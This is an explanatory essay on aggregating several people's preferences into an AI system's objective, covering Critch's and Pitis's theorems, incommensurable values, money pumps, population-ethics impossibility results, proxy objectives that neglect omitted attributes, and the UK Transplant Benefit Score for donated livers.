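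If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. They could instead tell it to give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 by her own probabilities, and Bob expects the same by his, so both prefer this arrangement, which is in effect a bet on the cake's colour, to an equal split.

A robot that looks at the cake and then applies fixed weights can't honour the bet. With a weight of w on Alice and 1 − w on Bob, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30w, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − w), and cutting it in half scores 20. The robot will give everything to Alice only if w is at least two-thirds, and everything to Bob only if w is at most one-third, so no fixed weight allows both.

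Critch proved that a Pareto-optimal robot must shift its owners' weights as it learns, multiplying each owner's weight by the probability that owner assigned to the robot's observations. The robot also uses each owner's beliefs to estimate how much that owner will benefit from an action. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, seeing that the cake is red changes Alice's weight to 0.9 and Bob's to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, compared with 20 for cutting it in half and 3 for giving it all to Bob.

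To see where this rule comes from, consider the choice of a policy before the robot sees anything. The robot can pick between policies at random, which fills in any dents in the Pareto front. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises some weighted sum w₁E₁ + w₂E₂, where E₁ is what Alice expects by her probabilities and E₂ is what Bob expects by his. Each expectation adds up the possible observations, multiplied by their probabilities. The part that concerns a red cake is

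w₁ × P₁(red) × Alice's utility + w₂ × P₂(red) × Bob's utility.

The robot's best response to a red cake maximises this expression, which multiplies each person's original weight by the probability they gave to red. If Alice and Bob agreed about the chance of red, the probability would be the same in both terms and wouldn't affect the choice. Their relative weights would then stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

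The same arithmetic works for a series of observations. Suppose two stakeholders start with equal weights, and one gives rain a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.2. After a rainy day, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If neither changes their forecast, a second rainy day moves the weights to about 0.94 and 0.06, while a dry day makes them equal again.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a program of this kind and ran it on a simulated frozen lake. It acted on behalf of two people, called principals. One wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed a move would fail one time in five.

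On a lake where every move succeeded, the program first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. The principal who expected slippery ice had given those eight successes a probability of only 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, while the other had given them 1. On a slippery lake, the first move failed. The principal who believed in perfect traction had thought this impossible, so their weight fell to zero and the program went to goal 2.

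A principal who loses such a bet may want to leave the agreement. Desai and colleagues estimated the losing principal's expected gain at each stage and found that it dropped sharply when the program turned away from that principal's goal. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, acknowledge that the arrangement depends on the principals' willingness to uphold it afterwards.

Critch's theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice learns that Bob has already seen the cake, she should revise her estimate instead of betting against him. The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights, since a robot that serves only Alice can be Pareto optimal. It also doesn't give people a reason to report their beliefs honestly.

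Pitis objects that the result is socially worse when the system has better information than its principals. In the cake example, the bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever the cake's colour, while an equal split produces 40. If the robot knows that red and green are equally likely, it can calculate that each owner's expected utility from the bet is only 15. Both owners prefer the bet to half a cake because at least one of them is badly mistaken. Pitis concludes that designers should try to bring the probabilities into agreement, and he considers it justifiable to evaluate everyone's interests with the system's own probabilities.

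His objection is stronger for public services than for privately owned robots. Alice and Bob may choose to bet, and they might refuse to share a robot that ignores their beliefs, but residents of a flood-prone neighbourhood haven't chosen to bet. A family that underestimated the chance of rain needs protection from flooding as much as its neighbours do.

### Different time preferences

A discount factor is the fraction of a reward's value that remains after each step of waiting. With a daily factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes tomorrow and 0.81 if it comes the day after.

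Pitis considers an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play brings a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, while work brings a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the discounted totals for work and play. The two objectives could also belong to two different people.

| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
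| Always work | 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3.00 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow onwards. Seen from today, playing tomorrow is worth 0.25 and working tomorrow is worth 0.27. But when tomorrow comes, playing is worth 0.5 and working only 0.3. An agent that makes a new plan each day with the same weights will put off work every day and end up with the worst plan in the table.

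Pitis proved that this is a general problem. He assumed that each stakeholder and the system follow expected utility theory, and that the system satisfies Pareto indifference. He also assumed dynamic consistency, meaning that what someone wants today for tomorrow is what they will still want tomorrow. The method of combining preferences must work for any individual preferences, including those with different discount factors, and each individual's preferences must be able to affect the result. No system can satisfy all these axioms if its preferences about the future don't depend on the past.

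The central step of the proof compares two plans that start tomorrow, after the same action today. Suppose that, measured tomorrow, one plan is better than the other by d₁ for Alice and by d₂ for Bob. The system can add these gains with its weights and then apply its own discount factor, γ. Or it can apply Alice's and Bob's own factors, γ₁ and γ₂, and then add. Both calculations give the value of the difference as seen from today, so they must agree:

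γ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂) = w₁γ₁d₁ + w₂γ₂d₂.

If two plans are equally good for Bob but not for Alice, then d₂ is zero and the equation holds only if γ equals γ₁. By the same argument, two plans that are equally good for Alice but not for Bob require γ to equal γ₂. Alice and Bob must therefore have the same discount factor, although the axioms allow their discount factors to differ.

Pitis's solution is to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after each step. If play and work both start with a weight of 1, their weights on the second day are 0.5 and 0.9. Playing then scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and working scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The agent gave them the same values the day before, so it keeps to its plan and works.

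The agent needs some memory to do this. Pitis's method adds only one number per objective to the agent's description of its situation. Designers could instead store the full history, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. The method fixes the ratio between the weights but not the system's overall discount factor. He regards choosing that factor as a normative question and leaves it open.

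The repair also bases all later decisions on the first day's preferences. After ten days, the weight on play is only about 0.3 per cent of the weight on work, so an impatient stakeholder soon has almost no influence. One person might welcome help in sticking to a plan, but if a system runs for decades, the original weights bind people who had no say at the start.

Pitis therefore suggests historical discounting, in which the system gradually gives past preferences less influence and brings in current ones. He tries this on a version of his example in which the agent comes to value play only once every ten steps. With one setting, the agent plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step. By the first day's standards, this is worth 3.105, compared with 3.200 for playing once and then working forever. The agent gives up a little consistency so that later preferences have some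 influence.

Designers could avoid the problem by using one discount factor for everyone. Pitis asks whether an objectively correct factor exists but doesn't answer the question. Overriding people's patience seems harder to justify than overriding their forecasts, because we can check a forecast of rain against the weather but have no comparable test for how much someone should care about next year.

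### Which single objectives remain possible

Of these results, only Arrow's theorem rules out every form of single objective, and only when the system has nothing but rankings to work with. No formula can turn every possible set of rankings into scores and still meet his other conditions. The theorem also applies to a committee that tries to produce a collective ranking without using numbers. If the system has scores that are comparable between people, its objective can be as simple as their sum.

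Gibbard's theorem means that a system may have to maximise its objective using dishonest reports, but it doesn't exclude any objective. Thresholds are also vulnerable to dishonest reports, since residents of North could declare every plan except A unacceptable.

The results on beliefs and time preference rule out only objectives whose weights stay the same at every step. Critch's robot still maximises one weighted sum, provided it evaluates its whole policy before it sees the cake. Pitis's agent can also maximise one number, provided it keeps track of how far it has discounted each objective.

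## Values that have no common measure

Critch's robot and Pitis's agent change their weights over time, but at any moment each has an exact rate for trading one person's gains against another's. Harsanyi's completeness axiom requires everyone to rank any two prospects or judge them equally good. This may be too much to require, because councillors could know everything about plans A and C and still find no exact number of points for South that makes up for a point lost in North. If there is no such rate, an objective function makes the choice look more precise than it is.

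### The small-improvement argument

The standard example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre, who described a student in occupied France who could stay with his mother, who badly needed him, or try to reach Britain and join the Free French. Suppose he thinks neither option is better. If they were equally good, a slight improvement to one would make it the better option, just as adding a gram to one side of a balanced scale tips it. But if the journey to Britain became slightly safer, the student would probably be no closer to a decision, in which case the options were not equally good.

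The same argument applies to the council. Let A+ be a version of plan A that gives South 11 points instead of 10.

1. Neither A nor C is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than C.
4. If A and C were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than C.

A and C are therefore not equally good. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) traces the idea to a 1954 remark by the statistician Leonard Savage and shows that the argument depends on the fourth step, a form of transitivity.

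Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, objects that we can run the argument in reverse. Someone who is sure that preferences are complete can say that C is exactly as good as both A and A+, and give up transitivity instead. Van Hees and colleagues point out that such a ranking can be free of cycles and still allow a best choice, since A+ and C are each at least as good as every other option here. But ranking options by a single number requires both completeness and transitivity, so anyone who accepts the first three steps has judgements that no objective function can reproduce.

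### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

Philosophers disagree about why such choices are hard. One view is that the student doesn't know which option is better. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, replies that the choice would remain hard even if the student could predict exactly what he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare. A defender of the ignorance view can answer that the student still wouldn't know how much those outcomes are worth. On this view, the council's problem has a correct weight that is hard to find.

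Joseph Raz thought that the options in such cases are incomparable. Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that they can be compared, but that "better", "worse" and "equally good" are not the only possibilities. Two options may also be on a par, meaning they differ in quality but are in the same neighbourhood of value overall.

Her reason for thinking them comparable is known as the chaining argument. It starts with a poor version of plan A that gives North 30 and South 10, which is clearly worse than C and therefore comparable with it. North's score is then raised one point at a time until it reaches 100. If a single point can never make comparable options incomparable, A and C are comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". The same reasoning would show that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains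 we remove. The philosophers Messerli and Reuter found in empirical studies that people do not treat hard cases as incomparable, and that parity or rough equality fits their answers better. This is evidence about how people judge such cases, but it doesn't answer Elson's objection.

In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome argues that "better" is vague in the same way as "redder". Some purples are definitely redder than a given orange, some are definitely not, and some are borderline. We could make "redder" precise in many ways, and a comparison is definitely true only if it holds under all of them. For the council, each exact weight on North is one way to make "better" precise.

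Broome's main argument rests on a puzzle about Sartre's student. On Monday he could take a fairly safe route to Britain, but he stays with his mother. On Tuesday only a dangerous route remains, and he takes it. He ends up on the dangerous route when he could have had the safe one. If staying was definitely neither better nor worse than either route, he made no mistake on either day. If the comparison is vague instead, he definitely made a mistake, although there may be no answer as to when. Under any precise standard, either the safe route was better than staying, and he should have left on Monday, or staying was better than the dangerous route, and he should have stayed on Tuesday.

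Broome earlier relied on a more formal principle. If it is definite that X is not better than Y, but not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. He now accepts that this principle has counterexamples, though he thinks it may hold in ordinary cases.

### Chang's case for machines that recognise hard choices

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang applies parity to AI. She expects machines to make more and more decisions for us, as banking software already does with mortgages, and doubts that any government could stop this. She proposes involving people by designing machines that recognise hard choices, which she defines as choices between options on a par. She says current designs make no room for such choices.

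Chang holds that the relation between two options allows us to toss a coin if we are uncertain about them, if they are incomparable, or if it is indeterminate which we should choose, but never if they are on a par. There may still be outside reasons for a toss, such as saving time. According to Broome, Chang thinks people facing options that are on a par can create a new reason by committing themselves to something. A council that committed itself to leaving no neighbourhood badly served would have a new reason to choose C. But Chang also accepts that people sometimes drift into a choice without any commitment.

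Chang now leads a project on how AI systems handle difficult choices, funded by a UK research grant for AI safety (Oxford Faculty of Law, *The Parity Model*). In an interview with Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), she warned that on the present course we are "definitely going to get AI misalignment", meaning systems whose aims conflict with human values.

Wang shares the concern but thinks Chang doesn't explain what goes wrong if a machine can't recognise hard choices, since nobody demanded this of older software. Part of Wang's own explanation concerns training data. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have deliberated until they formed a preference. The record is the same in all three cases, so a system that learns from such records can mistake an arbitrary pick for a value.

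Existing methods don't detect the difference either. A self-driving car typically chooses its path by a weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress and other terms. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios so that the car drives reliably, and Wang notes that nobody claims the weights are the morally correct rates for trading one term against another. Listing the Pareto front doesn't help, because options on it may be equally good, incommensurable or very far apart in value. For example, if eating cake counts as an objective, preventing a genocide doesn't dominate eating a slice of cake, so both options can be on the front.

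### Money pumps

According to a well-known argument, people should not have gaps in their preferences, because others could exploit those gaps. Suppose the council holds a contract for plan A and has no preference between A and B, even if one of them comes with a small fee. It might swap A for B and then pay £1,000 to swap back, which would leave it with its original contract and £1,000 less.

The council could avoid this by refusing the second swap. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore constructs a sequence in which a cautious agent has to pay. Adapted to the council, it has four steps, all known in advance:

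1. Take A with a £1,000 fee, or go on.
2. Take A with a £2,000 fee, or go on.
3. Take B free, or go on.
4. Choose between A free and B with a £1,000 fee.

The council reasons backwards from step 4, where it might choose either A free or B with a fee. At step 3 it would therefore take B free, because going on could leave it paying for B and could not lead to anything it prefers to B free. At step 2 it has no preference between B free and A with a £2,000 fee, so it might accept the fee. At step 1, going on could therefore cost it £2,000 and could not lead to anything it prefers to A with a £1,000 fee. So it pays the £1,000, although it could have had A free by waiting until step 4.

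*There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a simple defence, which is never to choose anything worse than an option already turned down. The essay explains that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming. A council that follows the policy won't pay for B at step 4 if it has already refused B at no charge, and won't pay £2,000 at step 2 if it has already refused to pay £1,000. If it goes on at step 1, it will end up with A or B without a fee, so it no longer needs to pay as a precaution.

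Gustafsson assumes that only the options still available should matter, so that a rejected offer is like a sunk cost. This may be a reasonable standard for people, but software can easily keep a list of what it has refused. The policy has a different weakness. In a variation on Broome's example, both routes to Britain are clearly better than staying, so a student who wrongly stayed on Monday should take the dangerous route on Tuesday. The policy would forbid this because the dangerous route is worse than the safe one he turned down. A system that follows the policy therefore needs a way to recognise that an earlier refusal was a mistake.

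### Cycles in population ethics

The small-improvement argument relies on intuitions about particular choices. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, starts instead from general principles that conflict. They come from population ethics, which compares populations that may differ in size as well as in welfare. One theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four principles:

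- **Quality:** some population in which everyone has the same very high welfare is at least as good as any population whose members all have very low positive welfare.
- **Dominance addition:** raising everyone's welfare and adding people with positive welfare does not make a population worse.
- **Inequality aversion:** for any well-off group, there is some larger, badly off group such that giving everyone in both groups the same level in between would be at least as good.
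- **Egalitarian dominance:** if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.

Now consider four populations, where P is good enough to satisfy the quality principle.

| Population | Size and welfare |
|---|---|
| P | 1,000 people at 100 |
| Q | The same 1,000 people at 101, and a huge group at 1 |
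| R | As many people as Q, all at 2 |
| S | As many people as Q, all at 3 |

Q is at least as good as P by dominance addition. If the huge group is large enough, R is at least as good as Q by inequality aversion. S is better than R by egalitarian dominance, so by transitivity S is better than P. But P is at least as good as S by the quality principle. This is a contradiction, so no objective function can satisfy all four principles.

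Maximising total welfare violates the quality principle, and maximising average welfare violates dominance addition. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build either choice into a system while people disagree so much. He suggests the system should be uncertain instead, and proves how uncertain it has to be.

One way to do this is to use a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. Eckersley proved that the system must then leave at least two of the principles uncertain. Suppose it leaves only the quality principle uncertain, by not ranking P against S. The other three principles together still make S better than P, so the pair is ranked after all, and the ranking violates the quality principle. The same happens with any other principle, because the remaining steps of the cycle always connect the two populations that were meant to be unranked. If the system leaves both quality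 and inequality aversion uncertain, the remaining principles no longer rank either pair, and the contradiction disappears.

The system could also assume that a complete ranking exists and assign probabilities to the possible rankings. Eckersley proved that, in a cycle of n principles, at least one then has a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. Every complete ranking violates at least one principle in the cycle, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1. With four principles, at least one has a 25 per cent or greater probability of being violated.

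These proofs apply to any cycle, including the majority vote between a clinic, a library and a gym. To respect the majorities without contradiction, the council has to leave at least two of the three comparisons open. The cycle in population ethics, however, depends on adding people, since P differs in size from both Q and S. Dividing a fixed budget between the present residents of North and South adds nobody, so this theorem gives the council no reason to abandon its weighted sum. It is more relevant to a health service whose decisions affect how many children people have. Eckersley thinks similar conflicts are likely between almost any competing objectives, such as freedom and fairness, but he doesn't prove it.

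### Ranking by a range of accepted weights

A partial order can still be useful to the council. Suppose the parties can't agree on an exact weight for North but all accept that it should be between 0.4 and 0.6, with the rest going to South. The system could then rank one plan above another only if the first scores higher under every weight in that range.

| Weight on North | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Plan D |
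|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 46 | 64 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 55 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 64 | 46 | 50 | 40 |

D loses to every other plan under every accepted weight, so the council can exclude it. A, B and C stay unranked because which of any two is better depends on the weight. Each plan's total changes in a straight line as the weight changes, so a plan that beats another at both ends of the range also beats it at every weight in between.

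The rule also passes the small-improvement test. Raising South's score under plan A from 10 to 11 doesn't put A above C, because A still scores only 46.6 when North's weight is 0.4. Raising it to 17 does, because A then scores 50.2 at that weight and more at higher ones. Wang proposes a similar design, in which a system contains several reward models with slightly different weights and has a preference only when they all agree. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who explain incommensurable options as ones we are permitted to rank either way. Wang didn't test whether the design works in practice.

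The width of the range is itself a value judgement, and it can determine whether a compromise remains an option. If the parties narrow the range to between 0.45 and 0.55, A and B both score at least 50.5 under every weight and C drops out.

Even with the wider range, C's position depends on how we understand the disagreement. C is unranked against A and against B, so if the options are truly incomparable or on a par, the council may choose it. But under each weight, either A or B beats C. If Broome is right that the weights are just ways to make "better" precise, then C is definitely not the best plan, although neither A nor B is definitely better than it.

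A simpler system might store only the range of each plan's totals and rank a plan higher when its range lies entirely above another's. But Plan A's totals range from 46 to 64 and those of the version with 11 points for South from 46.6 to 64.4, so the system couldn't rank them, even though the second is better under every weight. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* gives a more general objection, with a mathematical proof that intervals of value can't represent options on a par.

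Designers also have to be careful with dominance if stakeholders have gaps in their own preferences. Many writers define dominance using "not worse for anyone" instead of "at least as good for everyone", and the philosopher Brian Hedden shows that this can lead to cycles. Suppose both neighbourhoods like an extra such as parking or a café, but have no preference between any clinic and any library, even if only one has the extra.

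| Option | North gets | South gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clinic with parking | Library |
| 2 | Clinic | Clinic with parking |
| 3 | Library with café | Clinic |
| 4 | Library | Library with café |

Option 1 is better than option 2 for North and not worse for South. By the same rule, 2 beats 3, 3 beats 4, and 4 beats 1. Software that eliminated every option beaten in this way would eliminate all four. Under the correct definition of dominance, none of the four dominates another.

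### Choosing among unranked options

The council still has to choose among A, B and C. Eckersley lists several things a system can do when its objective doesn't settle the choice, and says that none is ideal.

The system could ask a person, which suits Chang's proposal and works well for a decision that the council makes once a year. The councillors might narrow the range of weights or commit themselves to a new priority. Wang points out that a self-driving car would be dangerous if it handed over every hard choice in traffic. A system that uses probabilities can ask less often. Under one of Eckersley's rules, it takes the option most likely to be best if that option's probability leads by a set margin, and otherwise asks. If all weights between 0.4 and 0.6 are equally likely, A and B each have an even chance of being best, so the system asks. If the weights are instead spread evenly between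 0.45 and 0.6, A has a two-thirds chance and B one third, so the system chooses A if the required margin is 33 percentage points or less.

The council could choose at random, though Chang would object if the plans are on a par. A coin toss between A and B gives each neighbourhood an expected score of 55, so the expected total is 55 whatever the weights. If the council judges gambles by their expected scores, the toss ranks above C, and the council has no reason to include C in the draw.

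Searching for more options can avoid the dilemma. A new plan that scored 65 in both neighbourhoods would beat A, B and C under every accepted weight, while one that scored 60 in both would beat only C. But the search takes time, and there may be no plan that beats all three.

The quickest method is to take any option that no other option beats. This is harmless for a single decision with little at stake. Over thousands of decisions, a program that always takes the first such option on its list could favour North every time because A comes before B. Designers can prevent this by rotating the order or adding a further test. Herbert Simon's account of satisficing, which also covers pay-offs whose components have not been combined into a single score, suggests setting a minimum for each component. With a minimum of 40 in each neighbourhood, only C remains.

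## What a chosen target leaves out: organ transplants and school buses

The council's table gives South a score for every plan, so councillors can see what South would lose under plan A even if they choose it. Many systems instead rank their options only by a target that somebody has picked, such as profit or predicted survival. This does little harm if whatever the target leaves out tends to rise and fall with it, but much more if the two compete for the same money, attention or donated organs.

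### How omitted attributes run down

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system whose objective covers only some of the attributes a person cares about. More of any attribute is always better, but they all draw on limited resources, so the system can't keep increasing all of them.

Their example is a feed of recommended content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and values the feed at the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four levels can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designer tells the system to maximise a proxy, which is revenue plus engagement quality.

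Suppose the feed starts with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being. The table follows it to the highest possible proxy.

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midpoint | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Up to the midpoint, revenue and engagement together gain 8 points, while diversity and well-being lose 4. After that, revenue and engagement gain about 4 more, while the other two lose 10. A designer who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement throughout.

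Diminishing returns explain the turn. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value added by spending one more unit of resources on it. Here it equals 1 divided by twice the attribute's level. At the start, the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and about 0.07 for well-being, so moving attention from well-being to revenue adds more value than it removes. At the midpoint all four sensitivities are 0.1, and any further move removes more value than it adds.

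They proved two general theorems. The first is that if the system settles anywhere, every attribute outside the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. If one of them were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy, so it would not have settled. This outcome isn't necessarily bad, because people may care so little about an attribute that the gain in the proxy is worth the loss.

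The second theorem gives two conditions under which the person is certain to end up worse off, by an arbitrarily large amount. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under some technical assumptions, the first condition holds whenever sensitivities shrink towards zero as levels rise. The theorem applies whatever method the system uses to search for improvements.

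In the feed example the damage stops at zero, because pushing diversity below zero would not free more attention. The theorem assumes that reducing an attribute always frees more resources. It also assumes that the system can keep optimising, which it can't do with a list of four plans. If the council left South out of its objective, it would choose plan A and South would get 10, but further optimisation could not make this worse.

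### Working with an incomplete objective

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that a designer usually cannot write a perfect objective. It compares objectives with contracts, which are routinely incomplete because providing for everything is costly or impossible. Some contracts leave gaps on purpose so that a third party can fill them later with better information.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell look for remedies that work even if the objective stays incomplete. The system could keep every attribute outside the proxy at its current level, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the feed example, however, this achieves nothing, because the squares of diversity and well-being already add up to 98, and revenue and engagement can't do better than 1 each with the remaining 2. The system would also need to track attributes that the designer left out because they were hard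 to list or measure.

Alternatively, people could revise the objective as conditions change. At each step, the proxy should contain the attributes with the highest sensitivity. At the start of the example these are revenue and engagement quality, so the original proxy is right as long as the designer stops the system at the midpoint. Revising the objective works if the system wastes no resources and changes things slowly enough for people to react. If the system might destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately.

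In the model, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. At each step, the system trades off the most and least sensitive attributes and holds the rest fixed. But to choose them, somebody has to know how much every attribute currently matters, including the hardest to measure.

### Whose target it is

The model has one person, and the objective describes only part of what that person wants. With many stakeholders, an objective can also fully describe what one of them wants. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) imagine a board of directors deciding what to do with a company's earnings. The board might prioritise investors and pay dividends if it has no union representative, but spend more on wages if it has one. Either decision could be optimal for the objective used to make it.

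Laufer and colleagues distinguish careless omissions from deliberate ones. A shirt company that minimises the cost of its textiles may switch to a factory with dangerous working conditions, either because nobody checked the conditions or because somebody chose not to count them. The formula is the same either way, so outsiders need evidence about how the company made its decision to tell which happened.

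The same values can also produce different results depending on whether each is the objective or a constraint. A city could let private bus companies maximise profit as long as they provide a set level of service in poor neighbourhoods, or it could run the buses itself and maximise access within a budget. Both arrangements include access and cost, but the private companies have no reason to provide more than the required service.

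When people complain about a ranking, it helps to find out which part of the system is at fault, because each fault needs a different repair.

| Fault | How to recognise it | How to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The ranking would still be wrong if every prediction were accurate | Change what the system scores |
| Data | Accurate predictions would change the ranking | Collect better evidence or allow for the uncertainty |
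| Weights | Everything that matters has a score, but in the wrong proportion | Change the points |
| Process | People can't understand, test, challenge or correct the ranking in time | Publish it, test it, consult people and allow appeals |

A real system can have several of these faults at once, as the scheme that allocates donated livers in the UK shows.

### A score for donated livers

Until 2018, the UK offered most donated livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients according to need. In March of that year a national scheme took over for livers from donors who had died by brain death. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from 2021 by the public body that runs the scheme, sets out how the Transplant Benefit Score works. For each compatible patient, a computer makes two predictions:

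- how long the patient would survive over the next five years with this particular liver
- how long the patient would survive over the same five years on the waiting list

The score is the first figure minus the second, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. NHS Blood and Transplant expected the scheme to increase the life-years gained from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

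The five-year limit matters more than it may seem. Suppose a younger and an older patient have the following prospects (the figures are invented).

| | Younger patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life with a transplant | 30 | 10 |
| Years of life without one | 3 | 1 |
| Gain over a lifetime | 27 | 9 |
| Gain within five years | 2 | 4 |

The younger patient would gain three times as many years, but the older patient would have twice the score.

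Researchers found a similar pattern when they modelled the score using records from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh, supplemented by synthetic data. The records covered 2,093 people with chronic liver disease whom the unit assessed between 2002 and 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete data and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The table gives the medians for two age groups. UKELD is a British measure of how severe liver disease is.

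| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Predicted survival without one | 861 days | 263 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Predicted survival with a transplant is capped at five years, or 1,826 days, and both groups come close to that maximum. Any decades a younger patient might live after that don't count. The two groups differ by only 26 days on this prediction but by 598 days on predicted survival without a transplant, so the second difference accounts for almost all of the gap between their scores.

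As a result, an older patient with a UKELD score below 49, the usual minimum for joining the list, could be likely to get an offer, while many younger patients needed a score above 60. The American and continental European schemes in the comparison did not prioritise patients by age.

The limit works like an extreme time preference, counting each day of the first five years in full and ignoring later days. Without it, the score would cover a whole lifetime, which could put most older patients at the back of the queue. How far ahead to look is partly a question of fairness between generations, which medical data can't settle. But PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, explains that the designers used five years because they lacked longer-term data. The organisations want the scheme to give more weight to later years now that more data exist.

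### Predicting a life without a transplant

Even if five years were the right period, the score could be wrong about what would happen to a patient who stayed on the waiting list. It requires an estimate of survival without a transplant in the third, fourth and fifth years, but there is little evidence to base it on because most patients get a transplant, die or leave the list within two years.

Past decisions also distort the evidence. When doctors gave livers mainly to patients in greatest need, the sickest people tended to leave the list just before they might have died. An analyst who dropped them from the data at that point would overestimate how long people survive without a transplant. For the original model, NHS Blood and Transplant's statisticians corrected for this by giving extra weight to similar patients who stayed on the list, but the estimates were very uncertain. Ranking patients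 by uncertain estimates tends to favour those whose benefit the model overestimates.

The choice of data had a large effect on which patients came first. In 2021, NHS Blood and Transplant simulated 14 versions of the score on 1,194 registrations and 559 donated livers from 2018/19. Patients with liver cancer made up 21 per cent of the list and came first for between 2 and 24 per cent of the livers, depending on the version. Much of the difference came from technical choices, such as which year's patients served as the baseline for survival on the list.

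A working group of six hospital doctors and two statisticians had to recommend one version. The table compares the version then in use with their choice.

| | Version in use | Recommended version |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, or removals because of worsening health | 49 | 48 |
| Cancer patient first in line | 5% | 15% |
| Estimated years of life for all patients | 4,086 | 3,886 |

The group recommended a version with about 5 per cent fewer estimated life-years than the version with the most, but one that put cancer patients first at a rate closer to their share of the list. It ruled out versions that put these patients first too rarely or too often, and it preferred survival curves that looked clinically plausible. In effect, the doctors added a fairness condition that the score did not contain.

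Because cancer patients tend to be older, this widened the gap between age groups. People aged 60 to 69 received 43 per cent of the livers in the simulation of the recommended version, compared with 37 per cent in reality. The group accepted this as a result of treating cancer patients more equitably. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score in October 2022.

### Deaths on the waiting list

Allen, Taylor and colleagues published the main defence of the scheme, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, in 2024. They had simulated ranking patients by survival without a transplant, by survival after one, and by the difference between the two. They compared the results by deaths on the waiting list and total years of life, and chose to rank by the difference, which became the Transplant Benefit Score.

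In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients lived longer after joining the list, and survival after a transplant did not get worse. These are substantial achievements, and a fairer formula that led to more deaths would be hard to defend to patients.

Later figures are less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, dated October 2025, follows adults who joined the waiting list for a non-emergency transplant.

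| Year of joining the list | Transplant within a year | Died, or left the list because of worsening health, within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 to 2016/17 | 65–71% | 10–11% |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 6% |
| 2019/20 | 70% | 8% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 12% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 9% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 9% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 8% |

The proportion of people who died or became too ill over two years was 12 to 14 per cent before the scheme, 9 per cent in each of its first two years, and 12 per cent for those who joined in 2022/23. Much of the early improvement had disappeared by then.

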